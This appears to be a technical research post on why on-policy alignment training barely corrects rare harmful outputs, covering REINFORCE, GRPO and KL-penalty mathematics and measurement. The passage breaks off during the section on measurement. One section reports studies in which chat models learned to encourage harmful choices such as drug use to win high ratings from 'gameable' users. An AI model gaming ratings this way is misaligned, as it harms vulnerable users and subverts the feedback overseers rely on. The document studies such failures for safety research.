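# Why on-policy alignment training gives little signal about rare harmful behaviors, and how to correct for it

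## On-policy training and rare harmful behavior

Developers commonly finish a language model with on-policy training, which means training it on its own answers. The model generates text, a scoring system grades it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. This corrects common faults quickly, but it does much less about a harmful behavior that appears in one answer out of a hundred thousand or a million, because the answers generated during training rarely include an example to correct.

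Even rare failures happen often at the scale of a public chatbot. A model that fails once per million answers and answers a billion queries a day fails about 1,000 times a day. If the developer tests it on 10,000 answers before deployment, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. At one failure per hundred thousand answers, the same test still shows no failures about 90% of the time, and the deployed model fails about 10,000 times a day.

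A billion queries is now a modest number. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the United Nations University's digest of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users then. It has since reached 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). By contrast, a test of 10,000 answers is larger than usual. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries.

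### The training loop

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole output:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the output before token $t$. A *policy* is a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy. For an agent that runs commands or browses websites, a rollout is one complete sequence of actions. A *failure* is a rollout that shows the harmful behavior, and the *failure rate*, written $p$, is the probability of a failure, either for one prompt or for a stated mix of prompts.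 Because $p$ sums the probabilities of all outputs that show the behavior, it can be much larger than the probability of any particular answer, which is tiny for answers of a few hundred words, whether good or bad.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people have chosen the one they prefer. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) gives the usual assumption that a person prefers an answer with score $r_1$ to one with score $r_2$ with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. Under this assumption, people prefer an answer that scores two points higher about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

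After that, the loop repeatedly samples rollouts from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and updates the policy. A rollout's *advantage* is its score minus a baseline, often the average score of the rollouts for the same prompt. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and four rollouts score 3, 4, 4 and 5. The update favors whatever distinguished the 5 and suppresses whatever distinguished the 3. All four rollouts were polite, so the update contained no example of rudeness.

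Developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward to keep the policy close to a fixed reference model, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that maximizes its score without limit can drift into outputs that score high but read badly, or into a few stock answers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. To estimate the divergence, practitioners sample from the policy, compute the log-probability of each sample under both models, and average the difference, as Lambert describes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

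One might suspect that this penalty is what keeps rare failures alive, since it ties the policy to a reference model that already has them. Mostly it is not. Lambert gives the policy that would maximize the penalized reward exactly:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model fails once in a million rollouts, $\beta$ is 1, and failures score 10 points below everything else. The ideal policy then fails about $e^{10}$ times less often, or once in 22 billion rollouts. At a billion queries a day, that is one failure every three weeks. With a $\beta$ of 2, it would be nearly seven a day. The ideal policy has a very low failure rate, but training by sampling may produce a policy that fails far more often. Several developers have dropped the KL penalty for reasoning models and agents (Lambert reports this for the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes),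 but they still train only on the rollouts they sample.

### Fixed datasets and fresh samples

Training is *on-policy* when the outputs it uses come from the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from any other source, such as human writers, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. The two main off-policy methods also have blind spots.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the demonstrations. For example, training on ten thousand polite recipes teaches the model to write polite recipes, and it makes insults less likely only because the polite words gain probability.

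Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes closer to what is needed because it pushes down bad answers without sampling new ones, a property that Tajwar and colleagues call a "negative gradient". It trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. But the bad answers must already be in the dataset, and developers typically produce the pairs by sampling from the reference model. If that model fails once in a million answers, 100,000 pairs (200,000 answers) would contain 0.2 failures on average. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that DPO may not generalize to bad outputs that its data lacks.

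Off-policy datasets have a major advantage here because a developer can deliberately include failures in them. One reason to train on-policy anyway is that it tends to do less damage to a model's other abilities. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and measured its general knowledge with the MMLU test. Its score fell from 43.6% to 36.4% after deliberately harsh supervised fine-tuning, but was 44.2% after a light on-policy run. This evidence is thin because it comes from one small model, and a gentle supervised run preserved MMLU just as well and improved the mathematics more. Tajwar and colleagues tested more broadly and found that methods with on-policy sampling, a negative gradient or both generally beat methods with neither. On-policy sampling helped most where the reference model seldom gave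 the best answers. These results are decent reasons to keep training on-policy and correct for its weak signal about rare failures.

### Three ways to be rare

"One in a million" can describe quite different situations, and a remedy that works for one may have no effect on another. We use three harmless examples throughout.

Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe, and the model gives a good one but ends one in a million answers by insulting the user. The prompt is ordinary, so the insult is rare only because the model is unlikely to produce it.

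Another user asks for an oven temperature in Roman numerals. Only one query in 500,000 is like this, but the model gives the wrong temperature in half of these cases.

A third user asks whether a film is worth seeing. The model almost never begins its reply with "I saw it last night", but when it does, it usually goes on to make up a trip to the cinema.

| Example | How often the prompt arrives | How often the reply begins that way | How often the failure follows |
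|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake insult | often | nearly always | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Roman-numeral oven | 1 in 500,000 | nearly always | 1 in 2 |
| Film anecdote | often | 1 in 800,000 | 4 in 5 |

Multiplying out gives a failure rate of one in a million in each case. In the pancake and film cases, this is the rate over rollouts for that prompt, while in the oven case it is the rate over the whole mix of queries.

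Jones and colleagues supply the vocabulary for separating the oven from the pancakes. They assign each query its own "elicitation probability", the chance that a rollout for that query shows the behavior. One of their measures counts the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the oven prompts count and the pancake prompt does not. Another measure is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers $n$ queries once each:

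$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

That one also includes the pancake failure. If each response to a request for the recipe has a one-in-a-million chance of insulting the cook, a million requests give a 63% chance of at least one insult. The difference between the pancake and oven failures also matters to developers searching for them. A developer who thinks of the oven prompt will almost surely see a wrong temperature within ten rollouts, but ten more pancake recipes are very unlikely to reveal the insult.

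*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that is useful for the film anecdote, between how often a policy reaches a given prefix and how probable each next token is once it is there. The paper is concerned with useful reasoning steps that a model seldom gets far enough to take, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful behavior, which can be very likely after a prefix that the model almost never reaches.

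The distinction between the pancake and film examples is not perfectly sharp. Once the model has generated the first few words of an insult, the rest is probably quite likely too, so those words could also be called a rare beginning. In practice, the cases differ because the film reply's rare opening is harmless in itself and comes first. A developer can place "I saw it last night" at the start of the response, a technique called *prefill*, and see how the model continues. Real failures can also mix the types, as when an odd prompt makes an odd beginning somewhat more likely.

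### Failures that training never samples

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues state that on-policy training directly lowers an output's probability only when it samples that output and the output scores below the baseline. They note that the probability can otherwise fall in two indirect ways. Training may raise the probability of other outputs, which must lower the probability of some of the rest, possibly including this one, because probabilities sum to one. Training may also lower the probability of similar outputs, and this effect may generalize to the unsampled output.

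The first indirect route is weaker than it sounds, because making good responses more likely doesn't necessarily make all other responses less likely in proportion. Suppose 90% of the policy's probability on the pancake prompt lies on good recipes, nearly 10% on mediocre but polite ones, and a millionth on insults. If training moves the good recipes to 99% and everything else shrinks in proportion, insults become ten times rarer. But the mediocre recipes are the ones that get sampled and marked down, so they may account for all of the lost probability, leaving insults as likely as before. An insult that follows an excellent recipe could even become more likely, because training raises the probability of the recipe before it.

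Generalization can do far more. The same parameters produce every answer, so if the model is sometimes rude about homework and training corrects that, the pancake insult may become less likely too. This probably accounts for much of the safety that ordinary training achieves. The claim must stay narrow because rare failures often become less frequent without appearing in the training data, although the developer can't control which ones decline or by how much.

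The other two examples depend even more on generalization. A training set of 20,000 prompts drawn from the same mix of queries has about a 4% chance of containing a Roman-numeral oven question. If it contains none, training will never sample the failure, however many passes it makes through the set, even though the failure rate on that prompt is 50%. The film prompt may well be in the set, but Nie points out that reinforcement learning updates the model on the responses it currently samples. If no rollout begins "I saw it last night", training doesn't directly correct the probabilities of what comes after those words.

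Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", let it generate at most two tokens, and rewarded outputs that a toxicity classifier rated as non-toxic. Because the outputs were so short, they could add up the total probability of every output containing a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words, instead of estimating it from samples. Two standard on-policy methods cut that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A third method, which used a second model to keep finding bad outputs, continued to lower it and ended far below the other two. All the methods reached almost the same average reward, so a developer watching only the reward curve could not have told them apart. The setup was far simpler than a deployed chatbot. However, the bad words were few and similar,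 which should have made it easier to generalize from the bad outputs sampled in training to the rest, and the standard methods still did not do so fully.

To reduce such a rate, a developer therefore first works out how weak the ordinary training signal is, and then measures the failure rate, which is too low to observe in a normal test. The developer next collects failures, since most repairs need examples, and gives them more weight in training than their frequency would. For rare prompts like the oven question, the developer adds adversarial prompts to the training mix, while rare beginnings like the film reply require training that starts from the bad beginning. If the developer already knows the bad output, a penalty can lower its probability directly. Finally, the developer tests the repaired model on failures that nobody collected, because users will find those.

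## How little a rare failure contributes to the update

An on-policy update corrects a failure in proportion to how often the policy produces it. If a failure appears once in a million rollouts, a thousand updates may leave its rate almost unchanged, even if the reward model detects every failure.

### What each rollout adds

REINFORCE is one of the simplest and most widely used reinforcement learning methods. It changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, which Zhao and colleagues write in this form:

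$$g = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$ and rollouts $y$ from the current policy. This average weights each rollout by its probability, so an output with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of one in a million. The factor $r(x,y)-b$ is the advantage, where $b$ is the baseline. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make this rollout more probable, and a negative advantage reverses it. In practice, developers can't compute the full average, so they use the mean over one batch of rollouts.

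Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all outputs always sum to one, so the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero. A good baseline only makes the estimate of the update less noisy.

To see how large $g$ is for a rare failure, reduce the pancake prompt to two outcomes. The model either insults the user, with probability $p$, or gives a polite recipe. A single adjustable number $z$, called a logit, sets the probability:

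$$p = \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A polite recipe gets a reward of 1 and an insult gets 0, so the expected reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of an insult. Its derivative with respect to $z$, the logit of $p$, is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about −0.000001 when $p$ is one in a million.

The same number comes from adding up the rollouts. Take the mean reward, $1-p$, as the baseline. An insult then has an advantage of $-(1-p)$, and raising $z$ by a small amount raises the log-probability of an insult by $1-p$ times that amount. For a polite recipe the advantage is $p$ and the corresponding factor is $-p$. Weighting each kind of rollout by its probability gives

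$$p\cdot[-(1-p)]\cdot(1-p)\;+\;(1-p)\cdot p\cdot(-p)\;=\;-p(1-p)$$

Polite recipes make up 99.9999% of the rollouts, but with this baseline they supply only a millionth of the signal, and insults supply the rest. With a baseline of zero, the polite recipes would supply the whole signal, but each would push $z$ down by only $p$, and the total would be the same. A cleverer way of rewarding politeness therefore doesn't solve the problem, at least in this simple case, because a polite rollout can move $z$ only by its advantage times $p$.

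### Each tenfold reduction costs ten times more

A small $p$ slows training a second time when the change in $z$ turns into a change in $p$. For a rare failure, lowering $z$ by 0.1 lowers $p$ by about 10% of its current value. An update that lowers $z$ by $p$ therefore lowers $p$ by only $p^2$. If $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, then for small $p$

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx -p^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)}\approx\frac{1}{p(0)}+t$$

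$1/p$ grows by one for each unit of training. Starting from a failure rate of 1%, or $1/p=100$, it takes 900 units to reach one in a thousand, another 9,000 to reach one in ten thousand, another 90,000 to reach one in a hundred thousand, and another 900,000 to reach one in a million. If each update instead lowered $z$ by a fixed amount, every tenfold reduction would take the same amount of training. The plateau in the DistilGPT2 experiment, where toxic outputs declined quickly at first and then hardly at all, has the shape this law predicts.

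Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the slow decline isn't peculiar to two outcomes. They gave every possible output its own logit and used the exact gradient. The gradient on a logit is then the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. They measured the shortfall, meaning the expected reward that the policy loses compared with always choosing the best output. After $t$ updates the shortfall is at most a constant divided by $t$. Once $t$ is large enough, it is also at least

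$$\frac{\Delta^2}{6t}$$

for any learning rate up to 1, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the best output and the runner-up. In the two-outcome pancake case the gap is 1 and the shortfall is simply $p$. For a policy that starts at even odds and uses the paper's learning rate of 0.4, the bounds put $p$ between $1/(6t)$ and $20/t$. Reaching one in a million then takes somewhere between 167,000 and 20 million updates.

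The upper bound can get much worse from an unlucky start. In one of their examples, three outputs have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% comes close to the optimum within 100 updates. With the 5% and 1% swapped, the policy first drifts toward the second-best output and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

Large language models violate both assumptions behind these bounds. One is that the policy is "tabular", meaning that it has a separate logit for every output. Such a policy cannot generalize from one output to another, so the law describes only the direct correction.

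Even a tabular policy gets a little indirect help when there are more than two outcomes. In the earlier example, good recipes rise from 90% to 99%, mostly at the expense of mediocre ones. Training raises the logit for good recipes, lowers the one for mediocre recipes by the same amount, and hardly changes the one for insults. Insults end up about three times rarer. For insults to become ten times rarer this way, good recipes would have to reach 99.9%. This help runs out as the ordinary faults disappear.

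The other assumption is that the method has the exact gradient, which requires the probability and reward of every possible output. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of estimating the gradient from sampled outputs instead, in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. Ordinary policy gradient still converges, and they prove that its expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, a weaker guarantee than with the exact gradient.

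They also examined natural policy gradient, which removes the factor $p$ from the update. With exact gradients, this makes the shortfall shrink exponentially. With sampled gradients, the method has to divide by the probability of each output it samples, so a rare output produces a very large update. Each output it samples also becomes more likely to be sampled again, so the method has a positive chance of settling permanently on a wrong one. More generally, they show that a method that uses only its own samples cannot shrink the shortfall faster than $1/t$ without some risk of settling on a wrong output. Their proofs cover a single prompt with noise-free rewards, so they don't establish the same limit for language models, but they are a good reason to look for information outside the policy's own samples.

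### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, dropped the tabular assumption. They considered any network that turns logits into token probabilities in the usual way, and they proved that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the output length, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across rollouts for that prompt. If nearly all rollouts earn the same reward, the gradient almost vanishes, whether that reward is high or low. The same bound applies to PPO, a refinement of the policy gradient, at the start of each iteration.

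For the pancake prompt, $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When $p$ is one in a million, $\sigma$ is 0.001 and $\sigma^{2/3}$ is 0.01. The two-outcome gradient was 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, so the theorem's bound is much looser than the simple calculation. The theorem shows that the signal must shrink in real networks too, but not that it shrinks in proportion to $p$.

Their experiments mostly concern the opposite of a rare failure, prompts on which the model almost always gives equally bad answers. The expression $p(1-p)$ is just as small for these prompts. Three of the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark had a considerable number of them. In one of the three, NarrativeQA, prompts with less initial variation in reward tended to show a smaller change in reward under reinforcement learning. The correlation between initial variation and change was 0.48, compared with 0.05 under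 supervised fine-tuning. To rule out bad luck in sampling as the cause, they also built classification tasks small enough to compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on these inputs in reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

Adam, the standard optimizer, does not fix this problem in a language model. It divides the gradient for each parameter by a running estimate of its size, so a uniformly tiny gradient still produces a step of normal size. This would help a great deal in the two-outcome example with exact gradients, because nothing else affects $z$. In a language model, however, every prompt in the batch uses the same parameters, and Adam rescales only their combined gradient. If 127 prompts each contribute 0.1 to a parameter's gradient and the pancake prompt contributes 0.000001, the pancake prompt's share is just as negligible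 after rescaling. Razin and colleagues used Adam throughout, and the effect persisted.

The obvious adjustments did not work either. On NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates gave at most 0.053, more random sampling at most 0.077, and a bonus for varied outputs at most 0.080. Adding a round of supervised fine-tuning first, which trained the model on answers from outside the policy, raised the reward to 0.537. The experiments used small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, and did not use rewards learned from human feedback.

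*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It found that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one if the accurate model gives nearly the same reward to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. So even if a developer perfects the reward model's judgment of insults, the rewards in a batch will look the same as before if the policy almost never insults anyone.

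### Counting failures in a training run

Consider a run of 1,000 updates, each with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt. It produces 1,024,000 rollouts in all. If the failure rate stays constant during the run, the expected number of failures is easy to work out:

| Failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 102 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 28,000 |
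| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.02 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

So at one in a million, more than a third of such runs would never produce the failure, and a typical run would produce it once. In the two-outcome case, with a learning rate of 1, that one insult in a batch of 1,024 rollouts lowers $z$ by about 0.001, which reduces the failure rate by a tenth of a percent. The exact-gradient law gives the same answer, since 1,000 updates take $1/p$ from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000.

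A real model may learn considerably more from one insult, because its learning rate isn't comparable to the one in this example and it can generalize to similar insults. But PPO and similar algorithms limit this by clipping their updates. With the common setting of 0.2, a batch stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by a fifth. A ten-token insult could still lose about nine tenths of its probability, but $p$ is the total probability of all insults, not just that one.

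In the oven example, by contrast, there is a 77% chance that none of the 128,000 prompts is a request for an oven temperature in Roman numerals, assuming developers draw them fresh from the normal mix of queries. But if one is, about half of its eight rollouts will be wrong, and the model will immediately get a strong correction.

### Groups without a failure

Group-relative training (GRPO) is among the most common methods for models that reason or act as agents. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and computes each advantage within the group:

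$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and denominator of each advantage are both zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE-RL*. The group contributes nothing to the update except through other terms such as the KL penalty.

When the reward registers only whether a rollout failed, a group is useful only if it contains both failures and non-failures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability of this:

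$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For small $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one failure is close to $Gp$. With eight rollouts and a failure rate of one in a million, that chance is 8 in a million, so 99.9992% of groups teach the model nothing about the failure. The share of groups with no instance falls quickly as an outcome becomes more common. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that 18.5% of groups of 16 contain no instance of an outcome with a probability of 10%, but only 0.33% contain none when the probability is 30%.

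Now suppose that one of the eight rollouts is an insult. The mean reward is 7/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The insult gets an advantage of −2.65, and each of the other seven gets +0.38. For a group of any size with one failure, the values are

$$A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{G-1},\qquad A_{\text{others}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

This group, with its one insult, pushes about two thirds as hard as any group can. In the two-outcome case, a group with $k$ failures pushes $z$ down by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is 0.33 for one failure in eight and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for four in eight. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a more general bound that fits this result, limiting a group's gradient to a multiple of the standard deviation of its rewards.

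The trouble is that such groups almost never occur. Multiplying the push, $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, by the probability of getting one, about $Gp$, gives the expected push per group:

$$-p\sqrt{G-1}$$

With eight rollouts this is $-2.65p$, compared with $-p$ for plain REINFORCE. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would take about 340 units of training instead of 900. But the push is still proportional to $p$, so each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as much training as the one before. Larger groups increase only the multiplier on $p$. If the developer splits a batch of 1,024 rollouts into 16 groups of 64, a lone failure gets an advantage of −7.94, but the batch still contains an average of 0.001 failures.

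In measurements of real training, normalization made even less difference. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared easy prompts with prompts that models struggled to learn, counting only the groups that produced an update. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplied the update by an average of 2.84 for the hard prompts and 2.43 for the easy ones, a difference of 17%. With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the multiplier can only range from 2 to about 3.

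A harsher penalty doesn't help either. If the penalty for an insult rises from 1 point to 100 and the other rollouts in the group all score the same, the standard deviation also grows a hundredfold. The advantage stays at −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight.

Reward models usually give graded scores, which rarely tie, so most groups lead to an update, but those updates concern differences other than the rare failure. Suppose a polite but mediocre recipe counts as wrong and appears 10% of the time. Then 57% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, and training appears to be working well, but only 8 groups in a million contain an insult.

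In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same situation for rare correct solutions to mathematics problems. They found that training can make rare solutions less likely without ever sampling them, because the common solutions gain probability and leave less for the rare ones. A model trained with eight rollouts per prompt instead of two answered more problems correctly at the first attempt but solved fewer within 256 attempts. This effect is harmful in mathematics but would be welcome for rare failures, and it suggests that the indirect route can matter in real models. But 256 attempts mostly reveal outputs with probabilities of around one in a hundred or one in a thousand, so these results don't show whether the effect holds for failures with a probability of one in a million.

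### Discarding or rescuing uniform groups

Uniform groups also waste computation in ordinary training, and researchers have worked hard to avoid them. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 59% of the 16,882 steps in a GRPO run on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports 85% of groups at the worst point of a run, which is still well below the 99.9992% for a one-in-a-million failure.

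The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, which a GRPO variant called DAPO uses. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExTra* that it keeps sampling until a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and they object that it discards the hardest problems. For rare failures, it would require too many rollouts. If only insults affected the reward, the developer would have to sample 125,000 groups, or a million rollouts, to find one mixed group. Each update would then push strongly against insults, but a batch of 128 mixed groups would take 128 million rollouts. If other faults also affect the reward, groups that vary because of those faults fill the batch first, and dynamic sampling doesn't strengthen the signal about insults.

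Another approach, from *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives uniform groups an artificial advantage by replacing the group's average with an estimate that never reaches 0 or 1. After eight successes in eight rollouts, the estimated success rate is $(8+1)/(8+2)$, or 90%, so all eight score a little above the baseline and training reinforces them. This saved computation on mathematics problems, but it can't do much about insults, because a polite rollout moves $z$ only in proportion to $p$, whatever its advantage.

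Chen and colleagues study safety directly, but they focus on the opposite extreme, where every response in a group is unsafe. When they trained reasoning models on harmful prompts, this happened in half of the eight-rollout groups. The rewards within such a group were identical, so only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, still affected the model. Unsafe answers persisted and became more diverse. Their method adds supervised training on safe reference answers and makes several other changes. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average error rate on their safety tests was 39% before training, 16% after ordinary GRPO and 6% with their method.

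They treat a prompt that yields only safe groups as one where training has succeeded. That is reasonable when error rates are in the tens of percent, but it would be a mistake for a deployed chatbot. A model that fails once in a hundred rollouts produces an all-safe group of eight 92% of the time, and one such group is not enough to tell it apart from a model that fails once in a billion.

The entropy bonus may even do some harm here. Chen and colleagues show that, among outputs with equal rewards, the KL penalty and the bonus together favor probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the KL coefficient divided by the sum of the two coefficients. This makes common outputs less likely and rare ones more likely. In a two-outcome case with $\alpha=0.9$ and no reward signal, a failure with a reference rate of one in a million would settle at about four in a million.

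### The floor under a KL penalty

So far the failure rate has fallen slowly but without limit. A KL penalty adds a limit, which would remain even if the developer could sample forever. In the two-outcome case, let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between a polite recipe and an insult, $\beta$ the penalty coefficient, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ the logit of the reference model. The gradient becomes

$$-p(1-p)\big[\Delta+\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

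The reward gap pushes $z$ down. As $z$ falls below its reference value, the second term becomes negative and cancels more of the push. The two balance when $z=z_{\text{ref}}-\Delta/\beta$. Since $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of an insult, this is the two-outcome case of Lambert's formula for the ideal policy:

$$\frac{p_\star}{1-p_\star}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

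Suppose the reference model fails once in a thousand rollouts and the reward gap is 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the lowest failure rate the policy can reach is 1.4 in 10,000, only a sevenfold improvement. With $\beta=0.1$, it is about 5 in 100 million.

The floor therefore depends heavily on the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$. If the reward model scores an insult only slightly below a dull recipe, the floor stays high, however often training samples the insult. A harsher penalty does help here, provided that the algorithm's normalization doesn't cancel it.

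A policy may never get near its floor. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies the whole gradient, so the approach is at least as slow as it was without the penalty. For $\beta=0.5$, $1/p$ has to grow from 1,000 to about 7,400, which takes more than 6,400 units of training. For $\beta=0.1$, it has to reach 22 million. A developer using the stronger penalty might well get close to the floor, but one using the weaker penalty would run out of computing time long before then.

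Mei and colleagues proved a result in 2020 that seems to contradict this but still allows very slow learning. They showed that an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a policy that picks every output equally often, makes the policy approach its optimum exponentially fast. But the speed depends on the smallest probability that the policy gives to any output. If that is one in a million, convergence can still take millions of updates. The optimum is also a compromise between reward and entropy, so it still gives some probability to bad outputs.

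Dropping the penalty, as the experiments in *LEEPS* (2026) do, removes the floor, but the failure rate still falls as $1/t$.

### Harmful strategies that earn a reward

The weak signal has one advantage. Training can't directly reinforce a harmful strategy until the policy samples it, even if the strategy would earn a high reward because the reward model is flawed or the users who rate the answers like flattery.

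In the two-outcome case the gradient changes sign, and $1/p$ falls by one for each unit of training. A strategy that starts at one in a million takes 900,000 units to reach one in a hundred thousand, then only about 100,000 more to become common. The developer would see no sign of the behavior for most of the run, and then it would suddenly become common.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied how much protection this gives. They trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated settings. In one, a therapy chatbot talks to users who are tempted by things like drug use, and another language model plays the users and rates the answers. Half of the users are "gameable", meaning they give high ratings to answers that encourage the harmful choice. Safe answers can also earn high ratings.

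The training method was GRPO with five rollouts per prompt. Eshuijs and colleagues contrast it with an earlier method, used by Williams and colleagues in 2025, that samples 160 trajectories, one per prompt, and trains on the ten best and the ten worst. Suppose each trajectory has a 1% chance of containing a harmful answer that users love. There is an 80% chance that at least one of the 160 trajectories contains it. If it appears once, it probably makes the top ten and becomes one of 20 training examples, which is eight times its share of the original samples. A single GRPO group of five has only a 5% chance of containing it.

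Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that earlier safety training acts as a buffer because GRPO can reinforce only what a model consistently generates. "Consistently" is too strong, since a harmful answer that beats four equally rated safe ones gets an advantage of +2 the first time it appears. But with only 3,000 rollouts in each of their runs, a strategy with a probability of one in ten thousand would have had about a 26% chance of appearing.

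Their best evidence for the buffer comes from two base models with 7 billion parameters that had no chat or safety training. In the therapy setting, these models learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation. So the protection came from the earlier training, not from size alone.

It was also unreliable. Larger chat models behaved better in the therapy setting but worse in the other two, where a general-purpose chatbot gave advice or discussed politics. In those two settings, the models had to infer from a user's writing style what the user wanted to hear, and the larger ones were probably better at this.

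The researchers also couldn't predict the outcome from the models' behavior before training. Three Qwen1.5 chat models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with no measurable tendency to exploit gameable users more than others. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training. Its exploitation then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smallest models in the family. A rewarded behavior that starts out rare should follow this pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish that rarity caused the delay.

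## Measuring a failure rate too low to observe directly

A developer needs to know roughly how high a failure rate is before trying to lower it, and whether it fell afterwards. At the rates considered here, a normal test is too small to determine either.

### What plain sampling can establish

The simplest method is to sample $N$ rollouts, count the failures and divide by $N$. If the true failure rate is $p$, this estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error, which for small $p$ is about

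$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

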